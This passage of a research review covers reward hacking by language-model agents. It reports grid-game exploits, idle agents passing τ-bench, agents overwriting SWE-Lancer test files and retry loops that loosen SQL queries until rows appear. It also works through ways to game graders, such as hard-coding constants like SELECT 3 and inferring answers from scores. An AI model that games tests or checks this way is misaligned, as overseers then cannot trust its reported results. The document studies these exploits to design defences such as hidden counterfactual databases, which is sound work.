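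Evidence from settings other than databases suggests that agents will take opportunities to exploit a reward even when they have very few actions. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had models play small grid games adapted from an older set of safety tests. Each prompt included a map drawn in text characters and the available actions, but not the goal or the reward rules. In the boat race game, the model receives visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures its progress around the track.

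The models almost always chose valid moves, but GPT-5-mini still stepped back and forth between two cells to collect the reward for one arrow. It averaged about 13 on the hidden score, where the maximum is between 45 and 50. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models did badly on both scores. Afterwards, on the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 on the visible reward and close to 0 on the hidden one. The training attempts never included a full lap, so GRPO had nothing better to reinforce. The researchers also tried assigning credit step by step, prompting for exploration and rewarding randomness, each in at least one game, but none fixed the problem.

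Aligning the two rewards helped in one game but not reliably in another. In the first, where the lava moved between episodes, models of every size learned to avoid it. In the second, set on an island, most models learned to walk into the water, because they lost a point for each step and drowning ended the episode sooner than wandering did. A penalty per step, which SQLEnv also has, can make giving up the higher-scoring choice for an agent that rarely succeeds.

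A small student experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward, because it changed only the reward and kept the actions the same. A controller with about 7,000 parameters repaired Python programs by choosing among eight named actions, such as editing, running the tests and stopping, while a fixed language model did the editing. With a reward just for passing the tests at the end, the trained controllers solved about 74% of the evaluation problems. With a small penalty for computation, they solved 78%. With extra rewards and penalties meant to encourage careful checking, they solved none in any of the five training runs. Choosing actions at random solved 48%.

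The controllers with the extra rewards ran tests in 31% of their steps and chose to stop in only 4%. With the penalty for computation, these figures were 8% and 19%. A controller that never stops can't earn the final reward, but it can collect bonuses until the step limit. In four of the five runs, the controller solved at least 80% of problems early in training before it collapsed. This happened even though the students had already limited the bonus for running tests to once after each edit. Eight harmless actions were enough for reward hacking here, but this was one tiny controller with one set of bonuses, and other researchers have used step rewards on code without such a collapse, for example by giving them only when the final answer is right.

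### Passing by doing nothing

No action space can remove the option of doing nothing. This matters when the correct result is sometimes to change nothing, as in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer and reads and changes a company's database through typed tools, such as one that cancels a reservation. The grader then compares the database with a target state.

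In some tasks, a customer asks for something that company policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the target state is the original database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such tasks make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent that returned empty responses passed all of them, so it scored higher on the airline tasks than an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. Every tool was typed and every argument was checkable, but this didn't prevent the exploit because the agent didn't call any tools.

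The grader also checked the agent's replies for certain text, so an agent could pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by copying the entire database into its reply. Limiting how many rows a tool returns would make that harder.

Typed actions could make it slightly harder for an agent to pass a task by doing nothing. A designer could add a refusal action that requires the agent to name the policy rule it is applying, so that an agent that does nothing always fails. An agent that refused every request would still pass the tasks where the request is forbidden, unless the grader checked that it had named the right rule. Similarly, a database agent that always returned an empty list would pass every question whose correct answer is an empty list.

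Several groups have since repaired the benchmark, mostly for other reasons. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or wording. HAL's reduced version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26. Because HAL removed tasks for faults such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and impossible dates, the remaining tasks may well include some that an idle agent passes. *SABER* (2025) corrects both the airline and the retail tasks and makes their policies clearer.

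The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, addresses idle agents more directly. According to its developer, Sierra, completing any task from its new task generator measurably changes the environment, so an idle agent should fail those tasks. A further release in March 2026 added corrected task sets, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Nobody appears to have published a new score for an idle agent on any of these versions, though it would be about the easiest test to run.

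### Limiting what an agent can reach

Restricting the action space has worked best against agents that interfere with the grader or find answers left where they can read them. For example, Zhu and colleagues report that agents in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, could overwrite the files that tested their work and so score 100% without completing any jobs. Blocking access to those files would remove the exploit.

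*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts like this when honest solutions exist. The agents could use a command line, Python and files, so their action space was largely unrestricted. One of the four task groups covers a whole data project: cleaning raw event logs, checking the data against a specification, extracting features, training a simple model, evaluating it on hidden data and testing it on corrupted data. Shortcuts included reading precomputed answers stored near the task's files and inventing results plausible enough to pass the checker.

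Thaman tested 13 models, none newer than 2025. Their overall exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pretraining data. R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, whereas V3 learned mainly from worked examples.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
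|---|---|---|
| Data project | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Searching logs | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up programs | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Rebuilding data from several files | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| All | 0.6% | 13.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the overall rates are 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%, so the gap is much too large to be chance. It suggests that a model's training history affects how much a designer needs to restrict it, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the hacking, because the two models differ in everything that came after their initial training.

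Thaman also *hardened* the environment, meaning that he made the shortcuts harder to use. There were four changes, which he tested separately and together:

| Change | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| A protected grader that rejects malformed output | 3.8% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four changes, the share of tasks that agents completed correctly went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within the noise, so these agents evidently didn't need the shortcuts. Restricting file access is the change most like a restricted action space, and on its own it removed a little over a third of the exploits. Most of the remaining improvement came from better checking. For a database agent, the equivalent of restricting file access is leaving saved reports and reference answers off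 the list of tables.

Thaman also tested harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available but more honest work to do. The median successful honest attempt went from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (an increase too small to mean much by itself). A restricted language can also make honest work longer, as a grammar without `DISTINCT` does, and so may encourage reward hacking.

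### The missing comparison

No published study appears to vary a database agent's action space while keeping its reward the same. This is a little surprising, since Epoch AI found that reward hacking was a top concern among 18 people it interviewed about building training environments. The file-access test comes closest, but it used models that were already trained, and it changed which files they could read rather than which queries they could write. The student experiment changed the reward and kept the actions the same. Davletiyarov and colleagues compared agents with and without an ontology check, but they counted completed tasks, not exploits.

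The experiment would be to train the same model on the same questions with the same execution-match reward, once with free SQL and once with slots, and count the lucky queries and hard-coded answers in each case. Every question would need a correct query in both languages, or the restricted agent would do worse for reasons unrelated to hacking. The model would also have to exploit its reward when writing free SQL, because if it produces no hard-coded answers there, the restriction has none to remove. The small models that Rai and colleagues trained may not have been capable of exploiting the reward.

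## What feedback messages do in retry loops

A model in a retry loop can exploit a weak check even though its weights never change. If the loop stops at the first query that returns any rows, the model can pass the check by loosening its query until rows appear.

Suppose the shop's owner asks which customers bought garden furniture. Nobody did, so the right answer is an empty list. An agent might make these attempts:

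```sql
-- first attempt: no rows
SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders WHERE category = 'garden furniture';

-- second attempt: no rows
SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders WHERE category LIKE '%garden%';

-- third attempt: Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev
SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders;
```

The first query was right. The loop rejects it and accepts the third, and the owner learns that all four customers bought garden furniture.

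Loosening always works in the end. If a query lists the rows that meet conditions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, dropping one condition can add rows but never remove any:

$$
\{\text{rows meeting } c_1, \dots, c_k\} \subseteq \{\text{rows meeting } c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}\} .
$$

Once the agent has removed every condition, the query returns something from every row in the table. With enough attempts, an agent in this kind of loop can therefore find an "answer" to any question, unless the table is empty.

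*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) named this kind of behaviour *in-context reward hacking*. In one of its experiments, an agent revised social media posts to attract more engagement, and the posts became more toxic. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, published later that year by Jane Pan and colleagues, a model revised essays in response to another model's scores, and the scores drifted away from human ratings. Neither experiment involved a database.

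### A loop that accepts any rows

Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, built a retry loop called LAST-CQ to find out which parts of such loops do the work. It answers questions about graphs by writing Cypher, as follows:

1. A program reads the graph's schema and lists its kinds of nodes, links and properties.
2. A model writes a query from the question and the schema.
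3. The database plans the query without running it, which catches invalid Cypher, and then runs it with a limit of one row, which catches queries that return nothing. If the query passes both checks, the system goes straight to step 5. If not, a model breaks the query into parts and a program checks whether the names in it exist. If some don't, another model call writes hints based on the schema.
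4. A model rewrites the query using the hints, the schema and the list of earlier attempts. The new query goes back to step 3, for at most two rounds.
5. The system runs the query in full. If it returns nothing, the model gets a fixed list of six suggestions and rewrites the query once more.

The suggestions include ignoring case, matching part of a text instead of all of it, and dropping restrictive labels, all of which loosen the query. Sometimes this is right. When one question asked for articles that mention new energy technologies, the first query searched for that phrase in organisation names and found nothing, and the rewritten query found rows by ignoring case. But an empty result looks the same whether the query has the wrong capital letter or the graph contains no match.

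Prokopiou and colleagues ran the loop on 2,471 questions with six models from 2025 or earlier. Of the 14,826 first attempts, 1,917 produced an error or no rows, and more than half of those came from Gemini 1.5 Flash. On average across the six models, the loop *recovered* 91.7% of these failures, meaning that the final query returned at least one row.

Other measures give a much less flattering picture of the same corrections:

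| Measure | Result | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Query returns at least one row | 91.7% | All failed first attempts |
| A language model judges the result at least partly right | 83.3% | Recovered queries |
| A person judges the result at least partly right | 65.6% | 122 corrected queries from two models |
| Result matches the reference exactly | 20.9% | All corrected queries |

One of the researchers labelled the queries without seeing the language model's verdicts and found 57 correct, 23 partly correct and 42 wrong. The language model accepted 16 of the 42 wrong queries as at least partly correct.

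Exact match is a strict measure, since a query that returns one extra column fails it, so the true success rate is probably well above 20.9%, though it is still well below 91.7%. Over the whole benchmark, the loop raised the share of questions that returned rows by 11.8 percentage points. Exact matches rose by only 0.5%, and a measure of textual overlap with the reference results rose by 3.1%. The loop helped, but it improved the answers far less than it increased the share of questions that returned rows, which its stopping rule was based on.

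The clearest failures come from questions whose reference query returns nothing, like the one about garden furniture. These make up 230 of the 1,917 cases (12.0%). The benchmark's overlap measure gives full marks to any non-empty result in these cases, even an invented answer. When Prokopiou and colleagues ran a version of the loop with plainer feedback, it returned rows in 54 of the 230.

The full system may well have done worse. Only 118 of its 1,917 corrections ended without rows, so if the researchers counted recoveries by their own definition, at least

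$$
230 - 118 = 112
$$

of the 230 cases must have ended with rows that shouldn't be there. They don't report this total. On two models, they counted 3 such errors among 33 cases, which happens to be exactly the minimum that the same calculation gives for those models.

The system loosens a query only once after an empty result. In the version with plainer feedback, that pass turned 23% of correct empty answers into wrong ones. If each further pass did the same to the remaining correct answers, three passes would turn about 55% of them. This is only a rough estimate of what a loop with more passes might do, because the researchers tested only one.

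In another test with the same budget, two of the models made three attempts at each question, and the system kept the first one that returned rows. The overlap scores were 10.8% and 11.4% lower than with a single attempt. The selection rule may not explain the whole drop, because sampling several different attempts requires more randomness, which may have lowered their quality.

The text-to-SQL system in *SQLAgent* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats an empty result as a failure. Once a query returns rows, a language model checks whether they fit the question. That check could catch the list of all four customers, but it never runs on an empty result. If the right answer is an empty list, the best outcome is that the agent runs out of attempts and reports failure.

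More attempts can also make such a loop less accurate. Jiang and colleagues tested theirs on 547 difficult business questions. Accuracy rose to 25.8% at four rounds when the agent had a library of examples from each database, but without the library it peaked at 14.1% and fell sharply after five rounds. They suggest that confusing feedback led the agent to turn correct queries into wrong ones. The loop stops as soon as a query passes the checks, so this could happen only if a check had rejected a correct query.

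### Which details help

The hints in step 3 of LAST-CQ required an extra model call but improved results very little. Prokopiou and colleagues replaced them with the database's raw error messages and kept the rest of the loop. Exact matches on the 1,917 corrections fell from 20.9% to 19.9%. The hints did better on four models, equally well on one and worse on DeepSeek.

This small lead depended on the generous scoring of empty answers. Without the 230 cases that had an empty reference result, the overlap score was 0.350 with hints and 0.365 with raw errors. A stricter comparison on 214 queries ruled out a difference of more than 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not a smaller benefit from the hints.

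They also cite similar results from Nikodem Tomczak's *CYGNET* (2026), which used different models and a different set of Cypher questions, CypherBench. There, a plain description of the database error worked nearly as well as the most detailed structured feedback and used far fewer tokens.

Ray and Goyal (2026) got very different results in an experiment outside databases. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, they built a system, VeriHarness, and tested it on 50 small text adventure games generated by TextWorld. Each game has three rooms, four objects and a goal that takes two steps. The model submits a plan of up to four commands, and the system runs it from the start of the game. If the plan fails, the model gets feedback and tries again, for up to four attempts in total.

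In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. The basic feedback message was only that this command wasn't allowed. A fuller version also included the rejected command and its position in the plan. The fullest versions added a list of up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point. With that list, the model replaced the invalid command, took the spork and won.

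These are the numbers of games that each model won with each kind of feedback:

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and permitted commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in JSON, with an error label | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

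The fullest feedback raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for Qwen (95% confidence interval 28 to 60) and 42 for Llama (28 to 56). Most of this gain came from the list of permitted commands, which added 36 points for Qwen and 40 for Llama over the version without it. Feedback in prose worked about as well as feedback in JSON, although the models needed slightly fewer attempts with JSON.

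The list also made extra attempts more useful. Ray and Goyal varied the limit on attempts for 15 of the games. Raising it from four to eight didn't help either model when the feedback was just an error message, but with the fullest feedback, Qwen went from 11 wins to 12 and Llama from 9 to 11.

Detailed feedback helped a lot in the text games but little in LAST-CQ, probably because LAST-CQ's model had the graph's schema in its prompt whether it received hints or raw errors. A hint that named a valid property therefore added no new information. The models in the text games had no information about which commands would be valid after their first move. Neither group tested this explanation.

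If this explanation is right, lists of permitted names should help most when an agent can't see the whole schema, as at the start of an episode in *SQLEnv*. One could test it by removing the schema from the prompt in LAST-CQ's correction step and comparing the hints with raw errors again.

The gap may have other causes. The games were tiny, so a list of 12 commands may often have included the winning move. LAST-CQ also sent the same fixed suggestions after an empty result in both versions, so the comparison didn't test whether better feedback about *values* would help. A schema normally shows that orders have a category, but not that the shop spells one category "grocery".

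Longer feedback isn't always better, at least in training. In *SERL-SQL* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a second model used the database's responses to assign credit to parts of an agent's queries. The trained agent scored 75.5% on BIRD when the second model received only the immediate response to each query, and 74.3% when it received a fuller record.

Feedback can't help with a mistake that the check doesn't detect. Ray and Goyal gave Qwen 15 programming tasks, each with one visible test and the rest hidden. All 15 first answers passed the visible test, so the model received no feedback, but one failed the hidden tests. The order-counting query goes undetected in the same way.

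### Feedback that gives away the answer

The most informative feedback would compare the agent's result with the correct one. A system can do this only when it has a reference query, as in training or on a benchmark. This feedback also makes it much easier for the agent to cheat on the task.

InterCode, a set of interactive coding tasks, includes a prompt that John Yang and colleagues wrote for an agent called GameSQL. The prompt presents the task as a game with many turns. After each query, the agent sees the output and a score between 0 and 1 based on how many rows were right. The game ends when the score reaches 1. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) reprints the prompt.

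Suppose the owner asks which customers bought groceries, and the score is the number of rows shared with the correct result, divided by the number of distinct rows in the two results combined. An agent that knows the four customers' names can answer without looking at a single order:

| Names in the agent's query | Score |
|---|---|
| Ana | 0.33 |
| Ana, Ben | 0.67 |
| Ana, Ben, Dev | 0.50 |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 1.00 |

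The score falls when the agent adds Dev, so it swaps him for Chloe and wins. Every query is a list of constants.

With $n$ possible names, an agent can try each name alone, keep those that score above 0, and submit them together. This takes at most $n + 1$ queries. If the agent learned only whether each list was right or wrong, it might have to try all $2^n$ combinations. For ten names, the maximums are 11 and 1,024 queries.

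Numbers can leak even faster. Imagine that the correct answer is a count $a$ between 0 and 1,000, and an agent that returns $x$ sees the score

$$
1 - \frac{|x - a|}{1000} .
$$

Some training rewards measure how close a submitted number is to the correct one. With such a reward, an agent could submit `SELECT 0`, get 0.997 and infer that the answer is 3. GameSQL's score wouldn't reveal a number this way because it counts correct rows. Rewards that measure closeness are much easier to exploit if the agent can see them during an episode and still change its answer.

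Even a bare verdict of right or wrong gives the agent information if it can keep trying. Of the hundred simple queries about the shop's orders, 19 return 3, but only one of those is correct. An agent that guessed at random among the hundred would probably find one of the 19 within ten attempts, and the retry loop would end whether or not it was the correct one.

It is unclear whether real agents exploit their scores by hard-coding answers. GameSQL succeeded on 73% of questions, or 84% when it also received the relevant parts of the schema. The standard agent that Sarukkai and colleagues used, which could submit only once, succeeded on about 75%. If GameSQL was exploiting its score, it gained little. But the standard agent also had worked examples to follow, and nobody checked GameSQL's queries for hard-coded answers.

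### When the loop keeps its successes

Sarukkai and colleagues saved an agent's successful attempts and showed it similar ones when it faced new questions in later conversations. Its success rate on InterCode's SQL questions rose from 75% to 79%, with no change to the model's weights.

A saved success can still be a bad example. The researchers found that some successful attempts contained poor decisions and led to failures when the agent used them as examples. They therefore rated each saved attempt $\tau$ by

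$$
Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i} ,
$$

where the sums run over the tasks in which the agent saw $\tau$, $f_i$ is the number of times it saw $\tau$ during task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it succeeded at that task and 0 if not. Keeping the best-rated attempt for each task, and periodically replacing the worst collection of examples with a copy of the best, raised success to 82%.

The rating removes examples that lead to visible failures, but $o_i$ comes from the same kind of check that accepted the original attempt. If the agent copies a saved attempt that counts orders instead of customers, and the copies keep passing by luck, the example will keep its high rating. A wrong query that passes by luck can then spread from one question to others, much as it can in training.

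The system that Jiang and colleagues built explores a database in advance and saves example queries to a library only if they return rows. An agent that learns from this library gets no examples of questions whose correct answer is an empty list.

### Safer messages

The evidence favours messages about what the database permits over messages about what the grader expects. Suppose an agent looks for the category `'Groceries'` and gets a count of 0. Here are three messages that it could receive:

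| Message | What a program needs to write it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The count is 0 | The query's result | Doesn't reveal the misspelling |
| The category column has no "Groceries"; its values are clothing, grocery and toys | The database | The agent may pick a value even when none fits |
| Your answer scores 0.997 | The reference query | Gives away the answer |

A good test of a feedback message is whether a program could write it without the reference query. The second message passes this test and the third fails. Feedback that passes can also be given in live use.

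Ray and Goyal recommend that programs report what they expected whenever possible, and their own feedback describes the permitted commands as "expected". This was harmless in their games because the list came from the game's state, not from a winning plan. A developer who followed the same advice for a database agent might send the agent rows from the correct result.

Systems with typed actions can produce the second kind of message easily, because they already have to track which tables, columns and values are valid. Long lists are a problem for them here too. Ray and Goyal showed at most 12 commands and didn't test longer lists. For a column with thousands of customers, returning a few close spellings would probably make more sense than listing every name.

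An empty result needs different treatment from an error. The agent should usually recheck its query, since the reference result was non-empty in 88% of the cases that LAST-CQ tried to correct. But the loop should still allow an empty answer. If the query filters on a value that doesn't exist, a program can search for similar values and report them. The agent can then correct `'Groceries'` to `'grocery'`, or confirm that a shop has never sold garden furniture and submit the empty list.

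The scoring also has to accept an empty result when the correct answer is empty. For some of their measurements, Prokopiou and colleagues used a stricter rule under which two empty results match and an empty result never matches a non-empty one. An agent that always returns nothing then passes every question whose correct answer is empty, so a developer should include only a small share of such questions and report their results separately.

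## Scoring queries on hidden databases

A grader that has the reference query can run it on any database, including ones the agent has never seen. A wrong query that matches the reference on the shop's five orders may not match it on other orders. A developer can therefore score the agent's final query on several databases and give full reward only if it matches on all of them.

### From altered tables to test suites

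The idea began as a way to clean up training data. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) had thousands of questions about Wikipedia tables, with the right answers but no queries. For each question, a search found about 25,000 short programs that gave the right answer, many of them by luck. One question asked where an athlete's last first-place finish occurred, and the answer was Thailand. One program instead picked the first-place finish with the longest time, which also happened to be in Thailand.

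To expose such programs, Pasupat and Liang made new tables by redrawing the values in each column. In one new table, the last first-place finish was in China and the one with the longest time was in Germany. Crowd workers then answered each question on five altered tables, and the researchers discarded any program whose answers differed from theirs. The workers' answers sometimes conflicted with those of correct programs too. No program survived for 11.3% of the questions, and the correct programs were discarded for 9%. On the rest, the method removed 92.1% of the lucky programs.

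A reference query makes the crowd workers unnecessary, because the grader can compute the right answer on any altered database. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, used this to build their test suites for Spider and other benchmarks:

1. A program makes near misses by changing one thing in the reference query, such as a number or a column name, or by deleting part of it. Each reference query on Spider has 94 near misses on average.
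2. The program generates 1,000 random databases that fit the schema. It mixes in the constants from the reference query and values close to them.
3. It keeps a database only if some near miss gives a different result from the reference query there and matched it on every database kept so far.

One near miss for the question about grocery customers lacks `DISTINCT`, so the program would keep the first database in which somebody had bought groceries twice.

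This left an average of 42 databases per question. Zhong and colleagues used them to regrade the answers of 21 systems. Wrong queries had passed on the original databases for 6.5% of questions on average, and for 11.0% of the hardest ones.

Running all 1,034 reference queries took 75 minutes on the test suites and 1.2 minutes on the original databases. For training, where an occasional error matters less, Zhong and colleagues suggested that a single random database might be enough. Its verdicts matched the full suite's on all 21 systems.

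Zhong and colleagues also saw two weaknesses. First, random data can break rules that everybody takes for granted. In a random database of basketball games, the recorded winner may have scored fewer points, so a correct query that compares the scores will fail. Second, somebody can always write a query that differs from the reference only in extreme cases. They had never seen a model do this, but they recommended checking again once researchers started to optimise for the test, as reinforcement learning does.

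### Hidden copies as a reward

Rai and colleagues turned the idea into a training reward. The agent explores the original database $D_0$ as usual. The grader also has $K$ *counterfactual copies*, $D_1$ to $D_K$, which are altered versions of $D_0$ that the agent never sees. There are usually two. Let $C_k$ be 1 if the agent's query matches the reference query on $D_k$, and 0 otherwise. The strict form of the reward is

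$$
R = C_0 \times C_1 \times \dots \times C_K ,
$$

which is 1 only if the query matches everywhere. The mean form is

$$
R_{\text{mean}} = C_0 \times \frac{C_1 + \dots + C_K}{K} ,
$$

which is 0 if the query fails on the original database and otherwise equals the share of copies on which it matches.

Each copy comes from a single edit to the rows that the question is about. The edits keep to the shop's business rules, which avoids the problem with the basketball scores. An *answer-changing* edit gives the question a different correct answer, for example by adding new customers. An *answer-preserving* edit leaves the correct answer alone but adds rows that expose one kind of bug:

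| Answer-preserving edit | Bug that it exposes |
|---|---|
| Give an existing customer another order | Counting orders instead of customers |
| Split a payment into two instalments | A join that multiplies rows |
| Add cancelled orders for existing customers | No filter on order status |
| Add refunds | Leaving out refunds |
| Add customers who have no orders | Including every customer in the database |

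The shop example shows why a grader needs both kinds. In one copy, a new customer, Eve, places a grocery order, so the correct answer rises from 3 to 4. In the other, Ana places a second grocery order, and the correct answer stays at 3.

| Query | Original | Copy with Eve | Copy with Ana's second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct grocery customers (correct) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Count grocery orders | 3 | 4 | **4** |
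| `SELECT 3` | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| Count distinct customers in orders 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | **3** | 3 |

The bold results are wrong. Eve's order exposes both remembered answers but not the order-counting bug, while Ana's order exposes only the bug. The strict form rewards only the correct query, but the mean form gives each of the other three 0.5.

A constant can't match two different answers, so `SELECT 3` would fail even if the agent knew about the copies. The copies still have to be hidden, because an agent that had seen them could submit

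```sql
SELECT 3 + COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Eve';
```

which returns 3, 4 and 3 and so matches on all three databases.

The toy example follows a case that Rai and colleagues found in their own agent. The agent's query for counting orders returned 15 instead of 12 on a copy of the database that had two repeat customers.

### What GRPO does with the new scores

Take the earlier group of six attempts at the grocery question, with two correct queries, one lucky query and three wrong ones. Under the strict form, only two attempts earn 1. The mean reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.471, which gives each correct query an advantage of

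$$
\frac{1 - 0.333}{0.471} \approx 1.41
$$

and everything else −0.71. For the mean form, suppose that the lucky query matches on one of the two copies and so earns 0.5:

| Attempt | Original only | Strict form | Mean form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct query | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.30 |
| The lucky query | +1.00 | −0.71 | +0.19 |
| Each wrong query | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.93 |

The strict form discourages the lucky query as much as the plainly wrong ones, whereas the mean form still encourages it slightly.

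The mean form does worse when the lucky query is the only attempt that gets any reward. That query's reward drops from 1 to 0.5, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which also halves, so the advantage stays at 2.24. The strict form gives all six attempts 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, which is better than reinforcing the query's bug.

Hidden copies will miss some bugs, but an imperfect check can still provide a useful signal. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues simulated this for join errors that execution match can't discourage because they never change the result. When they added error detectors to the reward, queries with such an error had an average advantage 0.79 lower than error-free queries. The gap was still 0.53 when the detectors missed 10% of errors and raised false alarms on 20% of error-free queries.

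### What the copies catch

Rai and colleagues tested the strict form on the same correct, buggy and hacked queries. They chose the copies in two ways. *Blind* copies are one answer-changing copy and one answer-preserving copy, both chosen at random. *Informed* copies are up to three that the researchers chose because they exposed the known bugs for that type of question.

| Databases used for scoring | Buggy queries earning full reward | Hacks earning full reward | Correct queries rejected |
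|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0 of 2,847 |
| Original and blind copies | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0 of 2,847 |
| Original and informed copies | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0 of 2,847 |

Blind copies stopped all 1,302 constant answers. The only hacks that still passed were 54 of the 235 queries that filter on remembered identifiers, because the copies changed the answer but not the identifiers of the rows it depends on. For example, if the owner asks how much customers have paid for groceries, and the copy changes the size of a payment without adding an order, a query that adds up the payments for orders 1, 2 and 4 still returns the right total.

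The bugs fared better. The share that earned full reward fell by 43%, short of the 50% that the researchers had set as their target in advance. Some types hardly changed:

| Mistake | Original only | With blind copies |
|---|---|---|
| Including every customer | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Leaving out refunds | 54.5% | 37.7% |
| Leaving out corrections to invoices | 69.3% | 36.0% |
| No filter on order status | 39.7% | 25.6% |
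| Join that multiplies rows | 30.3% | 20.2% |
| Counting orders instead of customers | 24.6% | 10.4% |
| Missing `DISTINCT` | 28.6% | 7.4% |

A random copy of the database often tests for a different bug from the one in the query. For example, splitting a payment into instalments does not reveal that a query omits refunds.

Informed copies avoid this mismatch, but their 1.5% is too low to be a fair estimate, because the researchers chose the copies to catch certain bugs and then tested them on those same bugs. An agent in training will make mistakes that the researchers did not test for. For example, 92.1% of queries with the wrong dates earned full reward until the researchers added a copy with orders placed right at the start and end of the year, which reduced the figure to 32.9%.

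A second generator gives a better idea of how the method would handle unfamiliar bugs. It makes general changes, such as replacing half of the customers or swapping the status of some orders, without aiming at any particular bug. On its copies, 17.2% of the buggy queries and 2.3% of the hacks received full reward, close to the results for blind copies.

The perfect record on correct queries is less impressive than it looks, because while building the test the researchers discarded any question for which a reworded correct query disagreed with the reference. The correct queries probably came from those rewordings, in which case none could have failed. The result still shows that a developer can build a large set of questions and copies on which correct queries pass.

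Hidden copies of the database don't replace a strict comparator. With a comparator that ignores duplicate rows, the copies reduced the share of buggy queries earning full reward from 37.5% to 27.2%. Switching to the strict comparator reduced it further, to 16.8%.

A simpler alternative might be to give the agent one larger database. The shop database with 150 customers, as many as the original and two copies combined, let through fewer buggy queries than the blind copies did (7.8%), since a larger database is more likely to contain a repeat order, a refund and a cancellation all at once. But it didn't stop any of the copied answers. A developer could make the visible database large to catch accidental bugs and add hidden copies to catch exploits. The hidden copies took only about a millisecond of computing time per attempt in these experiments.

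### Training on the hidden-copy reward

The new reward did not train a better agent in the main experiment, although the audit suggests that it should. Rai and colleagues started from a 3.35-billion-parameter model already trained on 353 worked examples. They trained it for 60 steps with ordinary execution match and, separately, with the mean form of the hidden-copy reward, using informed copies. They used three random seeds and kept everything except the reward the same.

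They then tested the models on 331 questions of types that hadn't appeared in training, and each model made eight attempts at each question. An attempt counted as *verified* if its query matched on the original database and on four copies from the second generator. The starting model scored 9.4%.

| Seed | Ordinary reward | Hidden-copy reward | Difference | Difference on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
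| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 | +1.9 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 | +3.3 |
| All | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 | +1.6 |

For every seed, the hidden-copy reward left the model slightly worse than it started. The ordinary reward did better on average, but its results ranged from 7.6% to 14.7%.

How sure can one be that the ordinary reward is better? If the only uncertainty came from the choice of test questions, the 95% interval for the difference would be −4.7 to −1.8 points, which looks conclusive. But another training run would give another model. Treating the three differences as the data, with a standard deviation of 4.22, gives

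$$
-3.2 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{4.22}{\sqrt 3} \approx -3.2 \pm 10.5 ,
$$

or −13.7 to +7.3. (The 4.30 is the usual multiplier for a sample of three.) The experiment is therefore compatible with the hidden-copy reward being much worse or quite a bit better.

The gain on Spider is just as uncertain. On Zhong and colleagues' test suites, the hidden-copy models averaged 29.3% and the ordinary ones 27.8%. The interval for the difference was −3.2 to +6.4 points. The starting model scored 29.1%, so most of the gap comes from the model getting worse under the ordinary reward. This comparison was not planned in advance.

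With differences that vary this much between seeds, detecting a true gap of two points would take roughly

$$
\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 4.2}{2}\right)^2 \approx 35
$$

pairs of training runs, for the usual 80% chance of success. The first pair cost about $5, so the whole experiment would cost under $200.

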